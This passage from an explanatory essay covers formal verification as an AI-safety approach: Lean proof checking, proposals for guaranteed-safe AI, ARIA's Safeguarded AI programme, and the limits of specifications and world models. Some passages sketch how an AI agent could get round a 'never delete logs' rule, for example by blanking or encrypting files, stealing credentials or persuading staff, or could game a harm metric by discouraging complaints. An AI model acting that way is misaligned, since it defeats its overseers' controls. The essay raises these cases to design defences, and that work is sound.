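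No automatic check can catch every such case because, as *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) explains, a computer can compare two formulas, but only the user knows which behaviour the English description was supposed to allow. In one example, a program should return the last position at which a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. For the list 6, 0, 1, 2, 3, the right answer is 1, counting positions from 0. A reasonable-looking formula allows both 1 and −1, so a verifier using it would not flag a program that returned −1 for this list.

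### A proof that nobody had to read

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much of this difficulty disappears when a model writes in a formal language from the start. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026), Levent Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. The certified version has 17 million lines. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines. No one had to inspect Claude's neurons or decide whether its written reasoning reflected its computation.

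Lean fixes the rules for its symbols in advance. Suppose *h* is a proof of "if P, then Q" and *k* is a proof of P. Writing *h k* gives a proof of Q. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step, accepts this step because the P in *h* is the same expression as the P in *k*. If *k* were a proof of R, the kernel would reject it. Renaming P "pedestrian" throughout would make no difference, since the rule depends only on the form of the expressions. Fodor and Pylyshyn's two conditions for a symbol system therefore hold by design, and no experiment is needed to show that a symbol keeps its role from one line to the next.

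Because the kernel checks the finished proof, the process that produced it can be opaque. Claude could have found a step by sound reasoning, a lucky guess or a computation spread over a hundred thousand neurons, and the kernel would check it in the same way. Finding the proof may be much harder than checking it, just as an input that breaks a specification can be hard to find and easy to confirm. An invalid step would fail the check even if the model had written it to deceive. The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel, so it helped that several independent programs checked the proof.

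The certificate covers only the theorem. It does not imply that Claude's next proof will be valid or that Claude reasons soundly about anything else. This hardly matters in mathematics, because the kernel can check the next proof too. But a tax adviser or a driving system draws conclusions about the world, and for most of those nobody has written down premises and rules as exact as Lean's.

Even in mathematics, people have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros of a certain function (the inputs for which its value is 0) have real part ½, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. If the formal version had excluded a few more zeros by mistake, it might have been much easier to prove, and the kernel would still have certified the proof. The experts who vetted the formal statement had to read it and the definitions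 it depends on, such as that of the function, but they could leave the 17 million lines of proof to the kernel.

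## What verification-based alignment proposals would gain

Mathematicians could trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Claude found it. Several alignment proposals aim for the same kind of trust in AI systems that act in the world, such as one that drives a car or runs a company's servers. For these systems, the proof could be about the trained network, a program that does what the network learned to do, or only the actions the network proposes. How much forcing discrete symbols would help depends on which of these a verifier has to examine.

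### Proving things about the trained network

The most direct approach is to prove that the network itself meets a specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) summarizes principles for doing this that Sanjit Seshia and colleagues set out in 2022. One is to replace a network with a simpler abstraction that tools can analyse, and another is to split a proof about a whole system into proofs about its parts.

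Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 22.5 metres to stop. Whenever the car comes within 30 metres of a stationary obstacle, its detector reports the obstacle within 0.2 seconds. The car travels at most 3 metres in that time, so it stops at least 4.5 metres short of the obstacle. This proof doesn't need a formula for what an obstacle looks like, because "the car hits nothing" is a statement about positions. But it assumes that the detector works as described, and proving that would require the missing formula.

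Forcing a model to use discrete symbols could simplify the rest of the proof. If the detector had to pass one of 20 codes to the planner, a checker could check the planner's response to each one. The codes would not help prove that the detector picks the right code. Current tools can also handle only tiny transformers, and the codes would not make a language model small enough to check.

### Replacing the network with code

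Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, expect that powerful AI with safety proofs will generally not consist of neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look "far too messy" to verify. They would use networks to discover algorithms, then deploy those algorithms as ordinary code. The code would carry a proof that it meets its specification, and secure hardware would run only code that has such a proof.

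Tegmark and Omohundro describe two ways to get the code. A language model could write it directly, in which case the model's internal states don't matter and forcing them to be discrete symbols adds nothing. But they worry that a model able to express everything it knows as code might already be as capable as a human expert, and therefore dangerous. Alternatively, a second AI could examine the trained network and extract the algorithm.

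Forcing a model to use discrete symbols could make it much easier to extract a program from it. MIPS, the method that turned small recurrent networks into Python, failed on some networks because their memory was close to a finite-state machine but noisy. Discrete states would remove the noise, but they would also need program-like structure, or the extracted code would be an enormous lookup table. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes the verified addition program from this line of work as "a toy example".

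Tegmark and Omohundro argue that replacing a network with code need not reduce performance, because networks succeed by learning well and other software can run what they learn just as efficiently. Distilling a network into code makes verification easier only if a much simpler program can do the same job. A trained network is already a program made up of multiplications and additions, so copying it into Python line by line would preserve its performance and leave it just as hard to verify. A much simpler program exists for addition but may not exist for many other tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are less complex than a program that plays chess well.

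Tegmark and Omohundro also argue more generally that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. They are right that a property with no proof can be violated, because a checker could in principle go through every state. But there are usually far too many states for that, so a proof may exist that no one can find or write down.

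### Checking what an opaque network proposes

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal places no requirements on the network's internals. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier looks for a proof that a proposed action has only acceptable effects.

For example, suppose an AI proposes to send more electricity through a power line that carries 80 megawatts and has a limit of 100. According to the world model, the change adds between 10 and 15 megawatts, depending on demand. The load would be at most 95 megawatts, so the verifier approves the plan. If the range were 10 to 25, the verifier would reject the plan, even though the load might have stayed within the limit.

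The guarantee holds "even if the AI system remains uninterpretable", so forcing the network to use discrete internal symbols would add little. The plan and the world model have to be in a formal language, but the network can produce the plan by any internal process.

The exception is when the AI's output is itself a network, such as a controller that adjusts a motor a thousand times a second. A verifier then has to prove something about that network. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), suggests using neural certificates, which are learned functions whose existence implies that a system is safe. Suppose a controller has to bring an error *x* to zero, and a verifier proves that each step at least halves the size of *x*. The size of *x* is then a certificate that the error shrinks towards zero from any starting point, without simulating the whole run. This works on continuous numbers, so it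 doesn't require discrete states either.

| What the proof is about | What it requires of the network's internals | What forced symbols would add |
|---|---|---|
| The trained network | A structure that verification tools can handle | Fewer cases to check, if connections are limited too |
| Code extracted from the network | An algorithm that a second AI can recover | A lot, if the symbols have program-like structure |
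| The network's proposed actions | Nothing | Little |

### What "never deletes a log" has to mean

All three approaches need a specification. Consider the requirement that an AI agent managing a company's servers never deletes a log it was told to keep. Someone has to define nearly every part of this sentence before a proof can begin:

- "The agent" could mean only the model, or also the scripts it writes and other agents it starts.
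- "Told to keep" requires a rule about who can give the instruction and how. A computer can easily check whether a log is on a protected list, but not whether an email asking the agent to "hang on to last week's records" applies to it.
- "Deletes" has to cover more than the delete command. The agent could also blank the file, encrypt it and discard the key, or move it to a folder that another program empties every night.
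- "Never" needs limits, since no software can guarantee that a log survives a fire.

One way to define the requirement is to say that protected logs can only grow. Let *K*<sub>t</sub> be the list of protected logs at time *t*. For every log *ℓ* on the list,

$$\mathrm{content}_t(\ell)\ \text{ is the beginning of }\ \mathrm{content}_{t+1}(\ell)$$

If a log contains "09:00 login, 09:05 transfer", the entry "09:10 logout" can be added, but the first two entries must stay unchanged. This rule prevents the agent from blanking, encrypting or moving the file, without having to name each action. The agent could still remove a log from the list of protected logs and then delete it, so a second rule must allow only an administrator to shorten the list. Even then, an agent could switch off logging altogether without breaking either rule.

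The company could now give the agent access to the logs only through a small program that accepts two requests, "read" and "add to the end". Reading changes nothing, and adding to the end leaves existing entries intact, so protected logs survive any sequence of requests. This proof doesn't mention the model, but it assumes that the agent has no other route to the disk, such as a stolen administrator password, and can't talk an employee into deleting the file.

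A proof about the model would be much harder. The model outputs text, and whether a command or script deletes a log depends on the server that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a verifier can only relate inputs to outputs, not to outcomes. A discrete code labelled "intends to delete a log" could give engineers an early warning. But a proof that the code is never active would be useful only if the label were right, and even then it would not rule out an agent deleting a log by accident.

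Broader requirements are harder to verify. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* imagines a program whose innocent-looking requests trigger an unknown bug in a database server on the internet. Proving that a program never does this would require a model of every system it might contact, including undiscovered bugs. Proving that a program resists attack is easier, because the specification only has to describe the program's own behaviour.

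People disagree about what counts as harm, and whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on countless facts about the person who follows it. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful. Readable internal symbols would matter for this specification because a verifier would need a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs. It would also need proof that the symbols' labels are accurate, which neurosymbolic systems often fail to ensure. Designers could use a measurable stand-in for harm, such as the number of complaints, but a capable system might learn to discourage complaints.

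Supporters reply that many useful specifications are narrow, like the one for the logs, and that AI can help write them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases in which two candidate specifications disagree. If one requires that the file still exist and the other requires that it only grow, a blanked file would satisfy only the first, and a person could then choose between them. This still takes judgement, and Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not merely practical.

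### Where the work stands in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), may be the best-funded attempt to put these ideas into practice. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the world-model proposal. The original plan was to show that AI could run systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which would check the AI's proposals as described above.

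ARIA has since cancelled a planned phase of the programme's machine-learning research, shortly before applications closed. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the capabilities the programme needed would probably arrive without that research. ARIA moved the £18 million for the work into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper is now less likely to come in time.

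ARIA also dropped a second round of funding for physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Their subjects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme's *Funded projects* page also lists work on verifying neural networks and certifying AI agents, but most of the theory projects there are about how to model systems and state specifications. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

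The most impressive systems with guarantees of this kind are conventional software. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which has a formal proof of correctness. In a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components including seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers on real vehicles, among them a crewed helicopter. However, the effort such proofs require has grown steeply with the size of the software, a problem ARIA hopes AI will solve. The neural networks with such proofs are much smaller than many language models, and even the image classifiers in the 2026 verification competition had thousands of times fewer parameters.

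### Gaps in the model of the world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could catch bugs in the code, but it could not rule out a defective transistor or guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of the risk. If so, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

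Biology is even harder to model. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body of about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, leading researchers simulated 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. Scientists have mapped only about a millionth of a human brain in detail, so a simulation would also lack accurate starting data. And someone given a proof about a DNA synthesizer can't easily tell whether the real machine matches the one in the proof.

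A commenter on the post objected that the proposals are narrower than Dickson suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a synthesizer that provably can't make *certain* pathogens, which might only require checking sequences against a list of forbidden ones. But their paper also proposes verifying that the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit, and Dickson's criticism applies to that. Omohundro replied in the comments that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. He also argued that known physics covers everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter answered that in practice engineers rely on measurements at each level, since nobody can work out how water freezes from the equations for particles alone.

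World models can also include their own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which a plan is provably safe in the model for *n* steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. The plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If the model is wrong once in a thousand steps, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is 37%. Raising it to 99% requires a model that is wrong about once in 100,000 steps. Someone also has to establish the error rate *ε*, probably from observation, which brings back some of the uncertainty of testing. A capable planner could make matters worse by favouring plans that look safe only because the model is wrong about them.

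Because people's behaviour is hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest proving that a system is safe for every behaviour in a wide range. For example, a car might have to be safe whichever way a pedestrian steps. The proof then doesn't depend on predicting the pedestrian's movements, but if the range is too wide, staying parked may be the only action that can be proved safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues also answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to check those plans. But the AI's knowledge might exist only inside an opaque network, in a form no verifier can use.

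Dickson expected AI to help greatly with these problems only once it was far more capable than human experts, which would be too late. AI has since become much better at writing proofs, as its work on the Riemann hypothesis showed. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would probably help prove theorems, and doubted that it would help with modelling and specification. The Riemann hypothesis is little evidence that it can, because mathematicians had already stated the problem exactly and it needs no measurements.

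### The cost of discrete internals

Developers may avoid any safety method that makes their models worse. The codebooks that Tamkin and colleagues added to a language model reduced its accuracy about as much as shrinking it by 60% would. A company that accepted this loss would be competing with others that did not. Replacing general-purpose AI with verified software raises the same problem. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to build verified tools but calls them "uncompetitive" as a substitute for generally capable AI.

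Tegmark and Omohundro propose that all powerful hardware run only code with a safety proof, so that no developer could gain a competitive advantage by leaving the proof out. This would require worldwide agreement on hardware, and ARIA has concluded that timely agreement on the less demanding gatekeeper is unlikely.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that verification can take less work over time, because developers can reuse specifications and methods for each new system. AI-written proofs should reduce the work further. Dalrymple notes in the ARIA interview that proofs are harder to cheat on than tests, since an AI has to establish that its code is correct in every case. These replies work well for checks outside the network. The small program that protects the logs would work unchanged with next year's model, whereas developers would have to train a codebook into each new model, find out again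 what its codes mean, and accept any loss of accuracy.

ARIA's experience also suggests that specialized models are a risky investment. It stopped funding them because general-purpose models were catching up, and a language model built around discrete symbols would face the same competition. Weaker performance matters less in narrow domains. The verified controllers that Carr and colleagues extracted took slightly worse routes than necessary, which an operator might accept for a warehouse robot in return for a guarantee that it avoids obstacles. The language model that selects the robot's next shelf could remain continuous.
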